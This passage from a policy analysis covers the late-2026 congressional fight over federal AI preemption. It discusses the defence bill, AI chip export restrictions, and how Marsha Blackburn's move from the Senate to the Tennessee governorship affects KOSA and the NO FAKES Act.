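The annual defence bill was the last obvious vehicle for preemption in 2026. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reported that the House passed its version in July by only 216 votes to 212. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed its own version or voted on Grassley and Durbin's amendments.

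Congressional leaders were close to releasing a final text in early December. They had agreed to add three bills restricting exports of advanced AI chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Bloomberg for the expected release date. One bill would bar Nvidia from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The three bills concern trade and would not override state laws on how companies develop or use AI.

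Leaders could still have added preemption or a children's bill before releasing the text. Adding preemption would have been risky, because the defence bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate and Republican leaders had already failed to attach preemption to the previous year's bill. KOSA had more support, but House and Senate negotiators would first have had to agree on its duty of care.

### Blackburn leaves the Senate

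Blackburn narrowly won the election for governor on 3 November. Tennessee's constitution bars members of Congress from serving as governor, so she has to resign from the Senate before she takes office in January. The governor appoints a temporary senator to fill a vacancy, so either the outgoing governor, Bill Lee, or Blackburn herself could choose her replacement, depending on when she resigns. In November 2028, voters would then elect a senator to serve the rest of the term.

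Her victory left her little leverage. The White House no longer had to fear that she would obstruct preemption for another four years, and she could not promise to defend a deal in the next Congress. She could still vote and negotiate during the lame duck session, but Republicans would lose control of the House when it ended. If Trump could persuade House Republicans to accept the duty of care, their leaders would have only a few weeks to bring it to a vote.

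KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and the KIDS Act will lapse if they have not become law by 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. KOSA can probably survive Blackburn's departure. Blumenthal remains in the Senate, and more than 40 Republicans have sponsored the bill, so he should be able to find another Republican to lead it with him. Blackburn's influence among conservatives who distrust both technology companies and federal regulation will be harder to replace.

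A Democratic House may also be more open to KOSA, but Pallone, the obvious candidate to lead the Energy and Commerce Committee, negotiated and defended a bill without a duty of care. If he left the duty out because Republicans would not accept it, he could restore it once his party has a majority. Or he may prefer to leave it to the states, as he told the House in June.

The NO FAKES Act faces a larger change of sponsors because it will lose both Republicans among the four senators who released its first draft in 2023. Blackburn is leaving the Senate, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina did not seek re-election. Chris Coons, the Democrat who led the bill with Blackburn, will need new Republican partners. He should find them more easily than sponsors of most technology bills do, because record companies and several large technology companies support the bill, and whoever takes Blackburn's seat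 will also represent Nashville and its music industry.

If Congress passes Blackburn's federal bill with the January 2025 cut-off unchanged, it would override most new claims over fake songs that she signs into law as governor.
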